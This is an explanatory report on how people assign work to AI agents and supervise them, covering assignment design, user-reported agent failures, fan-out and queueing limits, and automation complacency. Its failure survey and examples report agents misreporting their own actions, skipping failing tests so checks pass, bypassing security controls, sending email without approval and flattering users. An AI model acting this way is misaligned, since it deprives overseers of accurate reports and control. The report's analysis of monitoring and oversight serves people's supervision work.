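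The paper lists four kinds of content for such an assignment. Purposes include which goal takes priority when two conflict. Authorisation boundaries define which actions, data and people are in or out of bounds. Considerations are the values and commitments that should guide the agent where no rule settles the case. Escalation triggers are the conditions under which it should hand a decision back. A trigger can concern a single action, such as an unusually large payment, or a pattern, such as a rising share of refused students. The list has no test for completion, probably because a secretary's work is ongoing.

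A supervisor does not have to come up with all of this herself. Much of it, such as her institution's confidentiality rules, comes with her job, and an employer could supply it as standard text. But her duties can conflict, for example when a student needs help on the day a funder expects a report. She may notice that she left the choice to the agent only after it has made one.

Park and colleagues found that some developers already work this way. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports the same from interviews with 17 experienced developers, who described setting limits in advance and planning with the agent. Neither study shows how much trouble an extra hour of preparation saves.

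### Contracts, authority and reversibility

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind treat the assignment as a contract. Their proposals are meant for a market in which agents hire other agents and people, and payment is held back until someone has verified the work. Several are also useful to one supervisor with one agent.

One is "contract-first decomposition", in which nobody hands over a task without a way to verify the result. If a result would be too subjective, expensive or complex to check, the person or system assigning the work splits the task until each piece can be checked on its own. The refund job splits well into finding the orders that used a discount, working out the correct prices, and subtracting. The method works less well for jobs like a market report, where every paragraph can be accurate while the recommendation is wrong.

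The contract also specifies how often the agent reports progress, what data it may see and how either side can renegotiate the terms. If the agent finds that the order database is missing three days in March, it should ask for new terms instead of estimating the missing orders without saying so.

Tomašev and colleagues propose giving agents standing permissions for routine work that is easy to undo. For serious work, an agent would get access only when it needs it and only for as long as the task lasts, sometimes with a person's approval. An agent that passes part of the job to another agent would pass on only the permissions for that part. The second agent might need the price list, for instance, but not the customers' names. For long chains of agents, they also propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept liability for everything that happens further down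 the chain or stop and ask the person for fresh authority. An agent's acceptance of liability means little unless a company backs it, so most offices would have to rely on the agent stopping to ask.

An agent's freedom should depend heavily on whether its actions can be undone. Sending an email or deleting a database entry is irreversible, unlike drafting the email or flagging the entry. The system can give failed work to another agent if the work is reversible, but should stop or call a person if the work is critical and irreversible. A supervisor can often apply this by letting the agent prepare everything and taking the final step herself, as the developer does with the refunds.

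All this takes time, and the authors accept that the paperwork isn't worth doing for short, predictable jobs of little consequence. They propose a design but report no experiment showing that it works. The design also assumes that people can say in advance what they want, which is the weakest point of any method that relies on careful assignments.

### What no assignment can foresee

An agent with an open-ended job will meet situations nobody anticipated, and adding rules doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the research leader allows her agent to decline unsolicited requests from journalists. Then an old collaborator writes to her as a journalist, and the permission no longer makes sense. She can add an exception for collaborators, but another fact could make that exception wrong too. Baum and colleagues accept that this makes a complete assignment impossible. They want the supervisor to write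 down what she can, perhaps rehearse it on simulated cases, and revise it after each run.

Revising an assignment can't undo harm the agent has already done. If it has sent an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, a better assignment next week won't get the manuscript back. Learning by revision suits frequent, small and reversible mistakes, while permissions and stopping points are needed to prevent the rest. Revision also takes regular attention from someone who delegated to save time. The authors warn that documented assignments and scheduled inspections can become a ritual that gives only the appearance of control.

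Another solution is for the agent to ask when the assignment leaves something out. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses to an incomplete request into three types: asking a question, stating an assumption and going ahead, or showing no sign of noticing the gap. Stating an assumption is often best for a report that someone will read anyway, since the reader can correct it, but it is a poor choice for a payment.

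A question is worth the interruption if answering it takes the supervisor less time than she would spend, on average, repairing wrong guesses. Suppose the agent would guess wrong one time in ten, and each wrong guess would take her 30 minutes to repair. Guessing would then take three minutes of her time on average, so a question she can answer in two minutes saves time. If the agent would guess wrong only one time in 20, the average falls to a minute and a half, and the same question takes more time than it saves. *LHAW* (2026), a test that removes information from long assignments, found that agents lacked robust ways of recognising what was missing and of asking only when the answer justified the interruption. Records of the agents' work also showed some of them cutting corners or removing restrictions.

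Asking more questions does not solve the problem either. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), agents asked a simulated user questions before starting software tasks, and performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew. The researchers trained a model to ask only for relevant information that the user could supply. It matched GPT-5's score of 36.8% while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. A real user, unlike a simulated one, would also have lost patience at some point.

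### What users report

Agents also depart from what the supervisor did write down. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), a team from Microsoft and the Georgia Institute of Technology, collected complaints about this in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums, written by 82,951 people between January 2025 and June 2026, for cases in which an agent handled a task in a way the user did not expect or want. They left out general grumbling, service outages and tasks the agent was unable to do, so the study is more about how agents behave than how capable they are.

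The researchers drew up an initial list of failure categories from 120 posts, then used a language model to search larger samples for categories they had missed, until it found no more. The final list had 23 categories in seven groups. A language model then applied the list to the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts.

| Group | Share of reported failures | Categories |
|---|---|---|
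| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Running on without progress (15.4%), using far more resources than the task warrants (9.1%), stopping too early (4.5%) |
| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%), departing from the expected course or plan (11.5%), making an unsuitable plan (1.8%), failing to adapt when circumstances change (0.5%) |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Misreporting its own actions, such as claiming steps it never took (10.3%), misdescribing files or systems (3.2%), its tools (3.1%) or its sources (0.8%) |
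| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Doing work outside the task (7.5%), taking consequential steps without asking (4.2%), bypassing a security control (1.3%), asking needlessly (1.2%), leaving its assigned role (0.8%), giving other agents too much work or power (0.6%) |
| Social behaviour | 6.8% | Overconfidence (3.6%), giving way to the user against the evidence (1.4%), flattery or excessive apology (1.3%), overrating its own work (0.5%) |
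| Exposing information | 2.5% | Disclosing data to people or systems that should not have it |
| Gaming the test | 1.9% | Passing a check without achieving its purpose |

In the largest category, one user described an agent that apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. The 30-minute limit in the refund assignment is there for such cases. Another user found that one of 15 files had not been updated, though the agent had said it was. A third asked an agent to make failing tests pass and found that it had marked them to be skipped. An agent could similarly satisfy the developer's own test for completion by putting every order on the unresolved list.

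Almost a quarter of the reports involve ignored instructions or abandoned plans, and in many of the abandoned-plan reports the user and the agent had agreed on the plan. Clearer writing helps when an assignment leaves something out, but it has limited effect when an agent doesn't follow the instructions or plan it already has.

This may be improving. Over the 18 months, failures to follow instructions and plans fell from 31% to 21% of all failures, while the share involving stopping and resources rose by an average of 0.6 percentage points a month. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models have become better at following instructions and that people now give them longer jobs, on which the models can waste more. That is plausible, but the shares add up to 100%, so when one kind of failure becomes less common, the other shares rise even if those failures are no more common than before.

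Evidence from actual work is more mixed. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examines 20,574 sessions with coding agents and finds 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions. These episodes became less frequent over time, but a growing share of them involved broken constraints or inaccurate reports by the agent. Supervisors can therefore expect agents to depart from assignments less often, but to break the limits they were given or misreport their work in a larger share of the remaining cases.

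### Why shares of reports are not rates

A supervisor cannot use the percentages in the table to estimate how often an agent will fail. That would require the number of jobs people delegated, including those that went well, and nobody knows that number for the Reddit posts. For example, 15.4% of reported failures concern agents running on without progress, but the share of all jobs that end that way is unknown. People are also more likely to post about something infuriating or costly than about a minor nuisance. More than half of the posts came from two forums, one devoted to Claude and one to models that people run on their own computers. The researchers also set their classifier to avoid false alarms, so it missed about a third of the failures in a sample that they checked by hand.

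Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 people who often delegated to agents, nearly half of them software engineers, about the failures they had experienced. Each person first described a failure from memory and then read short scenarios illustrating five of the 23 categories. People often didn't recall failures they had experienced. Only 36 described a specific failure of the relevant kind, and their examples covered 14 categories. Nobody recalled flattery or excessive apology unprompted, but 13 of the 16 people who read about it said it had happened to them.

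The ranking of failures by how many people had experienced them was almost unrelated to their ranking on Reddit (a correlation of 0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Flattery made up only 1.3% of the Reddit reports. Running on without progress, the failure reported most on Reddit, had happened to 11 of 17 people, but it was not the most widely experienced. The counts of people don't show how often a failure occurs per job, because they include anyone who had experienced it at least once. With only 14 to 17 people per category, a difference of two or three people means little.

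The participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice, on scales from 1 to 5. They rated bypassing a security control (4.24) and exposing information (4.14) as the most serious. Across the 23 categories, failures that participants rated as more serious also tended to be rated harder to notice (the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). Taking consequential steps without asking and misreporting actions were among the failures rated both serious and hard to notice.

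These are opinions about scenarios, and nobody tested whether the participants would have caught the failures. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than did people who only thought it could happen, so some of the pattern may come from fear of the unfamiliar. But the answers could also understate the problem. Five of 17 people said that an agent had bypassed a security control on them, and the same may have happened to others who never found out. This gives supervisors a reason to address such failures through permissions before the work starts, because they can't count on noticing them later.

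When asked what they would change in the long run, survey participants most often proposed better instructions, which made up 36% of the remedies. They proposed permissions mainly for agents that overstepped their authority, and manual checks mainly for agents that misreported their work or gamed a test. One participant discarded an agent's unrequested changes and redid the fix by hand, then began to spell out the scope of each task and to read the changes instead of the agent's summary. The survey did not follow up on whether any remedy worked. The team found only three papers with remedies for the most reported complaint, agents that keep running without making progress, and none of the three studied an agent working on a user's behalf.

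### Regretting work that was done well

An agent can also upset its user without making a mistake. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer. The students had it find a tuition deadline, write and send an email to a professor, compare three internship offers, plan a two-day schedule and check which version of an assignment to submit. The tasks used invented documents and a test email account. After each task, the students rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5.

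Students trusted the agent least on the email task (3.10, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 on the other tasks) and most wanted it to ask before acting (4.65, compared with 2.40 to 2.85). All 20 objected that it had sent the message without asking, although most thought the email was adequate or good. One admitted having told the agent to send it, but still wanted "a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions" before a person had reviewed the text. The researchers call this delegation regret, meaning that users accept the work as competent but regret that the agent acted without their approval.

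High stakes alone did not produce this regret. Submitting the wrong assignment would have harmed a student more than sending a clumsy email, but the agent only named the right file and left the student to submit it. Pochampally and colleagues think the regret comes from actions that can't be undone and that other people see. They acknowledge that their experiment can't separate these two features. Students also rated the agent's success lowest on the email task (3.70, compared with at least 4.30 elsewhere), so some of the lost trust may be due to the writing. The regret wasn't limited to irreversible actions, either. Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved their schedule as a file, which they could easily have deleted. A line telling them about the file would probably have been enough.

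The researchers propose that users set permissions by type of action. An agent might always ask before sending an email, never ask before searching files, and ask once before saving a file and remember the answer. With too many settings, people may give up and allow everything or nothing, and constant requests for approval during the work also cause problems. But an unnecessary question before an irreversible step does little harm. Mittal's participants rated the severity of needless asking at 1.93 out of 5, lower than almost any other failure on the list.

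## How many AI systems one person can supervise

The developer's third agent was stuck for six minutes while she was busy with the export button. A fourth would have given her another result to read and made it easier to miss a stalled download. Extra agents help only as long as she can give them the instructions and answers they need, and robotics researchers have a formula for estimating when a person can no longer keep up.

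### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can keep usefully busy. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) derives it from neglect time, which is how long a machine works acceptably with nobody attending to it, and interaction time, which is how long a person needs to get it working acceptably again. The paper's example is a robot that travels in whatever direction the user sets until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits.

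Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Suppose a coding agent works for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of the developer's attention. Meanwhile, she can attend to four other agents, so she can run five in total, a fan-out of (20 + 5) / 5 = 5. If she also needs two minutes to remember what the agent was doing each time she returns to one, interaction time rises to seven minutes and fan-out falls from 5 to 27 / 7, or about 3.9.

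Olsen and Goodrich divide the effort of interaction into four parts: choosing which machine to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do next, and putting the plan into instructions. They think the effort of understanding each machine's situation is probably the main limit on how many machines one person can direct, however capable the machines become. Software can choose the next machine, but the user still has to find out what has happened to it. The software may also choose badly. For example, if it shows a security guard whichever camera has picked up the most movement, it will mostly show trees on a windy night.

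A longer neglect time does not always help. A robot that drives more slowly can go longer without attention, but it gets less done. Instructions that let a machine work alone for longer may also take longer to write. An agent that runs for an hour after 40 minutes of preparation has a fan-out of only 2.5.

Neglect time also depends on the user, since people who distrust a robot step in before it needs them. Anthropic's figures suggest that users' habits also matter for its coding agent, Claude Code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that Claude Code's longest runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The growth was smooth across model releases, so better models are probably not the whole explanation.

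Benchmark results do not measure neglect time, which is how long a supervisor can safely leave an agent alone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a finding by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI models can complete, that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours. That figure is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

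Timing someone's thinking is hard, so Olsen and Goodrich also suggest measuring fan-out directly. One method is to add machines until performance stops improving. Another is to give the user more machines than she can handle and count at intervals how many are doing useful work. A developer could try the first method by comparing how many tickets she accepts per hour with two, three and four agents. Accepted tickets are a better measure than tickets reported as finished, because the reported number would also rise if she stopped checking the agents' work.

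### Queues and unnoticed problems

The formula assumes that agents need help one at a time. If two need it at the same time, one has to wait. The table shows the effect of this waiting, using a standard queueing calculation that keeps the averages of 20 and five minutes but lets both times vary at random (with exponential distributions). An agent counts as usefully busy while it works alone or has the developer's attention.

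| Agents running | Share of her time spent attending to them | Average wait for her attention | Agents usefully busy, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 1.0 minutes | 1.9 |
| 3 | 55% | 2.3 minutes | 2.7 |
| 4 | 69% | 4.0 minutes | 3.4 |
| 5 | 80% | 6.2 minutes | 4.0 |
| 6 | 88% | 9.0 minutes | 4.4 |

With five agents, she gets the useful work of four. Requests bunch together, so they wait more than six minutes on average even though she is idle a fifth of the time. A sixth agent adds less than half an agent's worth of work.

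This calculation still assumes that she notices every request at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, studied what happens when operators of several drones do not. They added wait time to the formula:

Fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1

Wait time includes the time a drone spends in the queue and the time before the operator realises it needs help. If the developer takes seven minutes per interaction and each agent waits another three, fan-out is 20 / (7 + 3) + 1 = 3.

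Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew planned routes by themselves. The operators changed the plans when targets or threats changed. In most versions of the system, they also gave the orders to arm and fire. Everyone completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13.

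Once operators had selected a drone in trouble, they took 82 seconds on average to solve the problem. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in a queue, and 264 seconds when the operator had not realised that they needed help. This second kind of delay made up 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Commonly, a drone kept circling because the operator forgot to fire, or flew into a danger zone while nobody tried to redirect it. The researchers inferred lack of awareness from inactivity, so operators may have been thinking silently for some of this time.

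Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out in the harder session by 36% to 67%, depending on which of four displays the operators used. The reduction was smallest with a system that armed and fired by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another system highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes to avoid them. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and long queues formed. Only three people used each display, so the exact percentages mean little, but the experiment shows that a planning aid can distract people from the work it is meant to help with.

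Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the queueing table, the developer reaches that level with about four agents. If each interaction takes seven minutes, three agents keep her busy 67% of the time. With these invented but plausible times, the formula's result of five agents is too high for everyday use.

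The formula also treats every request as equally important. A few minutes' delay does little harm when an agent is waiting to ask about the colour of a button, but an agent that is deleting the wrong records does more damage every second. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) warns that failing to reach a high-priority task in time can be catastrophic, even if the operator attends to everything else promptly. The developer should therefore keep some of her time free when one of her agents can do serious harm.

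Agents make some mistakes without asking for help. The agent that missed one of 15 files but reported updating them all would have counted as a success in any measure of neglect time based on when it stopped. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* bases its formula on activity time, which is how long a robot keeps working after an instruction. But a robot or a coding agent can be active for an hour without being safe to ignore for that hour. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a new model predicts fan-out more accurately than the usual models based on neglect time.

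### ParallelPilot: a test with coding agents

The most direct evidence on how many coding agents people can run comes from *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team mainly from Microsoft Research. The researchers first interviewed 14 people at their own research organisation who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Half were doctoral students on internships, and the others were engineers, senior researchers and managers.

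Running three sessions at once was most common, reported by eight of the 14 participants. Most people ran between two and four. No one had supervised more than eight in the ordinary way, though one person could send small, separate jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. On average, participants spent 45% of their coding time with several sessions and 49% with one. They usually started a second agent because they were tired of waiting for the first. One said that running five or six meant "pretty much always answering questions from the machine", which felt like coding full-time again.

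All 14 participants said that coordinating and monitoring the sessions took effort. Long and colleagues grouped the participants' ways of coping into five practices, whose initials spell PILOT.

| Practice | What the developers did | Trouble it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Split the work into small tasks, picked one to follow closely, and prepared the files, limits and success criteria for each | Agents start without the information they need |
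| Isolate | Gave agents separate files, or separate copies of the program | Agents overwrite each other's work |
| Log | Kept a written record of each agent's instructions, attempts and decisions | The developer forgets what she asked for and why |
| Observe | Arranged the screens so that a glance took in every agent | A change in one agent goes unseen while she works with another |
| Triage | Looked for the agent that most needed attention | An agent sits idle, waiting for an answer |

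Whether a second agent is worth starting depends largely on whether its work can be kept separate from the first agent's. Eleven of the 14 divided the work so that agents would not change each other's output. One found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have. Another accepted overlaps and resolved the conflicts later.

To decide which agent needed attention first, the developers relied on four signals: an agent finished, asked a question, reported an error, or took much longer than expected. Questions and errors required the quickest response, but the developers also missed these most often. Some watched for a spinning icon to stop, while others found out that an agent had been waiting for them only when they returned to its window.

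The team then built ParallelPilot, a web application that works alongside a developer's existing tools. The developer pastes in her tickets, and a language model shows which tasks depend on each other or would change the same file. It proposes an order and assigns the tasks to agents. While the agents work, the software saves their conversations and writes short summaries. A dashboard shows a card for each task, and the card turns yellow and blinks when an agent needs an answer. The developer still opens the agent's own window to reply.

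Sixteen people from the company tried ParallelPilot, 15 of whom rated themselves beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel. Each person worked on two invented applications, a dating site and a shopping site, using ParallelPilot for one and ordinary GitHub Copilot for the other. Each application had six tickets and a 20-minute limit. The researchers varied which application came first and which one people worked on with ParallelPilot.

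| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 | Yes |
| Tickets per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 | Yes |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 | Yes |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 | Yes |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 | Yes |
| Felt in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 | No |
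| Interventions redirected the agent (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 | No |

With ParallelPilot, throughput rose by 63% and 14 people finished all six tickets, compared with eight without it. In terms of fan-out, ParallelPilot mostly shortened the wait before someone noticed an agent and the time needed to choose which to help. It helped much less with deciding what an agent should do differently. When asked which setup made the results easier to verify, nine people saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose ordinary Copilot.

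A sample of 16 could easily miss a modest improvement in control, but the interviews suggest why any gain was small. Before the summaries, people had to work out what each agent was doing whenever they switched windows, which refreshed their memory of the code. With the summaries, they did this less often. One described this as "giving up my internal representation", and another admitted to thinking less hard. A third felt the plan encouraged them to keep moving instead of asking an agent follow-up questions.

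The gain of 63% probably overstates what a company would see. Participants didn't have to review the code or merge the agents' changes, and the researchers only lightly checked that each completed ticket had been implemented. Reviewing and merging take time, and review may limit how many agents one person can supervise before attention does. ParallelPilot also came with a short video on the five practices, so some of the improvement may be due to the video. Eight people used the tool first, and six of them said they applied what they had learned when they later worked without it. A developer may therefore get part of the benefit by checking which tickets touch the same files before she starts any agents.

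### Remote assistants for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies already run far more vehicles than they have remote assistants on duty. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about one assistant for every 43 vehicles, though not all the vehicles are necessarily on the road at once.

This is possible because the assistants do not watch the vehicles. When a vehicle's driving system is uncertain how to proceed, it sends a question to an assistant, whose advice it can accept or reject. Waymo says its vehicles provide over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, or less than 1.8 minutes per ride. That includes time spent waiting for questions, so the average ride must need very little of their attention.

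In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how often their vehicles call for remote help, and all of them refused to say, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without that number and the length of a typical call, nobody outside the companies can calculate fan-out or judge whether 70 people are enough on a bad day. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Markey has asked federal safety officials to investigate, and that his office said he would introduce a bill that includes reporting requirements.

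Companies differ in what they allow remote assistants to do. The trucking company Aurora told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that its staff can only advise and cannot drive a truck remotely. Tesla told the senator that its staff may take control and drive at up to 10 miles an hour. At Waymo, only a US team that handles crashes and other incidents can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Some of Waymo's other assistants work from two cities in the Philippines.

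Several companies also design their vehicles to pull over or stop safely if they can't reach an assistant in time. This makes a queue much less dangerous, as long as the vehicle can find a safe place to stop without help. Stopping is easier for a coding agent, because it can usually save its work and wait.

The arrangement depends on the vehicle detecting that it needs help and on the assistant giving the right answer, but an assistant who joins for a single question has little time to understand the situation. According to Markey's report, the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. The companies had all assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but in this case the vehicle did not correct the mistake.

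### Thousands of agents at once

The AI laboratory Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one platform. If each agent needed one minute of human attention a day, supervising them all would take 500 hours a day, or more than 60 people working eight hours each. The count of running agents is not a fan-out, because it doesn't show how many people supervise them or how much of the work is useful.

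Nobody can follow such a group one agent at a time, so people have to supervise it by reading samples, setting rules and using monitoring software. Simple arithmetic shows the limits of each method.

Sampling works for common problems. Suppose people read the records of 300 agents chosen at random from 30,000. If a tenth of the agents are wasting time in loops, about 30 of the records should show it. But if only 30 of the 30,000 are copying private data, the sample has roughly a 74% chance of missing all of them. Reading a few more records hardly changes this, so sampling is a poor way to catch rare, serious failures.

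Rules built into the computer system, such as a block on access to customer data, apply to every agent without taking up anyone's time, but a mistake in a rule affects all 30,000 agents at once.

Automated monitors can read every record, but people still have to deal with the alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of the agents each day, it produces about 300 false alarms. At five minutes each, they take 25 hours to clear, not counting the time spent on real problems. Setting the monitor to raise fewer alarms saves time but lets more problems through, so the people in charge have to decide how many failures they are willing to miss. A developer with three agents can put off that decision by reading every record.

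Adding agents can also just shift the delay to another stage of the work. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

### Comparison with human managers

Companies had to decide how many people one manager could supervise long before AI agents existed. Researchers call this number the span of control. Tomašev and colleagues review the subject but give no typical figure, because the best span depends on the organisation's goals, the kind of work and how much the organisation is willing to pay for reliability. Getting the structure right matters most for complex tasks. For AI agents, they suggest finding out how many an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate.

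Some habits from managing people carry over to supervising AI agents. An engineering manager interviewed by Long and colleagues checked on agents much as in short daily meetings with junior staff, asking whether the agents' approach made sense as well as whether they were making progress. Other interviewees assigned tasks based on the background material each agent had, as they would assign research assistants by expertise.

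A manager can supervise eight people partly because those people also supervise themselves. They remember past mistakes, ask each other for help and care about their reputations. They may also tell the manager that a plan is wrong. Junior staff sometimes keep quiet in front of a much more senior colleague, a problem first studied in aircraft crews. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI agents may also be reluctant to challenge a request, because their training favours agreement and following instructions. Assuming that silence means all is well would be riskier with agents than with an experienced team.

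Agents save a manager some work, since they need no pay reviews or career advice. But they also produce work much faster than employees do, so eight agents may send her more to read in a morning than eight people would in a week. Agents that are copies of the same model are also more likely than people to make the same mistakes. Three accountants who misunderstand a tax rule will probably do so in different ways, and one may notice another's error. Three copies of one model can all misread the rule in the same way, and the manager might take their agreement as a sign that she doesn't need to check.

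## Watching the work and stepping in

The developer caught her first agent editing the payment code because she happened to look at its window. To step in, she has to notice the trouble and understand the state of the work. Mica Endsley, a leading researcher on situation awareness, splits the out-of-the-loop problem the same way, into detecting that a system has failed and working out what state it is in.

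People can watch closely and still fail at the second part. Endsley's example is an Airbus A320 that crashed while approaching Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees.

### What people lose when a machine makes the choices

Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this loss of understanding in a navigation experiment. An expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a decision, helped people with the task and then failed. People who had lost situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure, and the size of the loss depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system worked. The researchers thought the most likely cause was a change from active to passive thinking. Someone who is given a route doesn't have to compare the roads, so she will probably remember less about the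 alternatives than if she had chosen the route herself.

Experiments of this kind often disagree, so Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis. Each compared at least two versions of a system that differed in their degree of automation, meaning how many steps of a task the system took over or how much control it had within a step. The team ranked the versions in each experiment from least to most automated and checked whether each measure rose or fell with automation. A correlation of 1 means that the measure always rose, and −1 that it always fell.

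| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore improved ordinary performance but made failures harder to handle. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther. The drop in workload narrowly missed statistical significance. In the navigation experiment, participants with more automation lost awareness and handled failures worse, and there was no relation between automation and workload.

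The pattern was stronger in six experiments that compared systems that only gathered or analysed information with systems that also chose what to do. In these experiments, the correlation was 0.68 for ordinary performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The second figure appears to come from only two of the six experiments, so it is better evidence that this difference between systems matters than of how large the effect is.

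These results also call for caution because most participants were students and the ranking method doesn't account for the size of each difference. Results for awareness varied widely too. In Endsley and Kaber's experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), both awareness and workload tended to rise with automation. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, because they believe complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave unpredictably.

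Despite these doubts, the boundary is useful for thinking about AI agents. A coding agent makes hundreds of small choices about which file to open, what to change and which test to run. A developer who only watches it is on the passive side of the boundary, even if she reads carefully. If the agent describes two ways to fix the discount bug and she chooses one, she has to think about how the program works, which may help her if the fix goes wrong.

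### Why people stop looking

Complacency affects whether people check an automated system's work at all. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for people's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it.

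This is a problem for supervising agents, because the supervisor can usually do something else while they work. The developer writes a ticket while the first agent runs, which creates the conditions for complacency. Her years of programming will help her recognise a bad change, but the review gives no reason to expect that they will make her check for one.

Supervisors often have good reason not to watch an agent constantly. If an agent makes one serious mistake in a hundred runs, watching every run in full would waste most of a supervisor's day. Whether she is being complacent depends on the error rate and the likely damage, and she may not know either.

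### Air France 447: four minutes and 23 seconds

On 31 May 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. It crashed into the Atlantic early the next morning, killing them all. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, reconstructs the last minutes from the flight recorders.

The captain left the cockpit at about 2:02, and a second copilot took his place. Eight minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed shown on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the autopilot disconnected. The copilot who was flying said "I have the controls" and pulled the nose up.

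| Time | Seconds before impact | What the crew could see or hear, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 263 | The autopilot disconnects. The copilot takes over and raises the nose. |
| 2:10:16 | 252 | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds". |
| 2:10:36 | 232 | The left display shows the correct speed again. The aircraft is still climbing, although the second copilot has asked his colleague several times to descend. |
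| 2:10:51 | 217 | A stall warning starts and continues for 54 seconds. The copilot keeps raising the nose. |
| 2:11:42 | 166 | The captain returns. Within seconds the speed readings fail again and the stall warning stops, but the aircraft is still stalled and falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. |
| About 2:12:17 | About 131 | The copilot lowers the nose. The speeds become valid again, and the stall warning returns. |
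| 2:14:28 | 0 | The aircraft hits the sea. |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift, so the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The crew knew immediately that the autopilot had disconnected and took 11 seconds to say that they had lost the airspeed readings. They then had more than four minutes left, but never worked out that the aircraft had stalled.

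The instruments made this much harder. The warning stopped while the aircraft was still in danger and came back after the copilot did something that would have helped. Someone who joined when the warning stopped, as the captain nearly did, could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. *Flying* quotes the investigators as saying that the problem "completely surprised" the pilots, who ended with a "total loss of cognitive control of the situation".

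All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable speed readings in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season, but according to BEA, they did not connect what they saw with the procedure for it. The accident shows how little time a person who takes over has to work out what is happening if they don't already understand it. It doesn't prove that the autopilot had reduced the pilots' awareness, because they also faced turbulence, faulty readings and confusing alarms.

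### The Uber test vehicle: looking up one second too late

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test vehicle operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. It was a failure of detection, even though a human operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the vehicle's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle, and did not predict that she would cross the vehicle's path. The operator was looking down at her phone for most of that time and looked up about one second before the impact. The vehicle sounded an alert with 0.2 seconds left, and the operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before it hit Herzberg.

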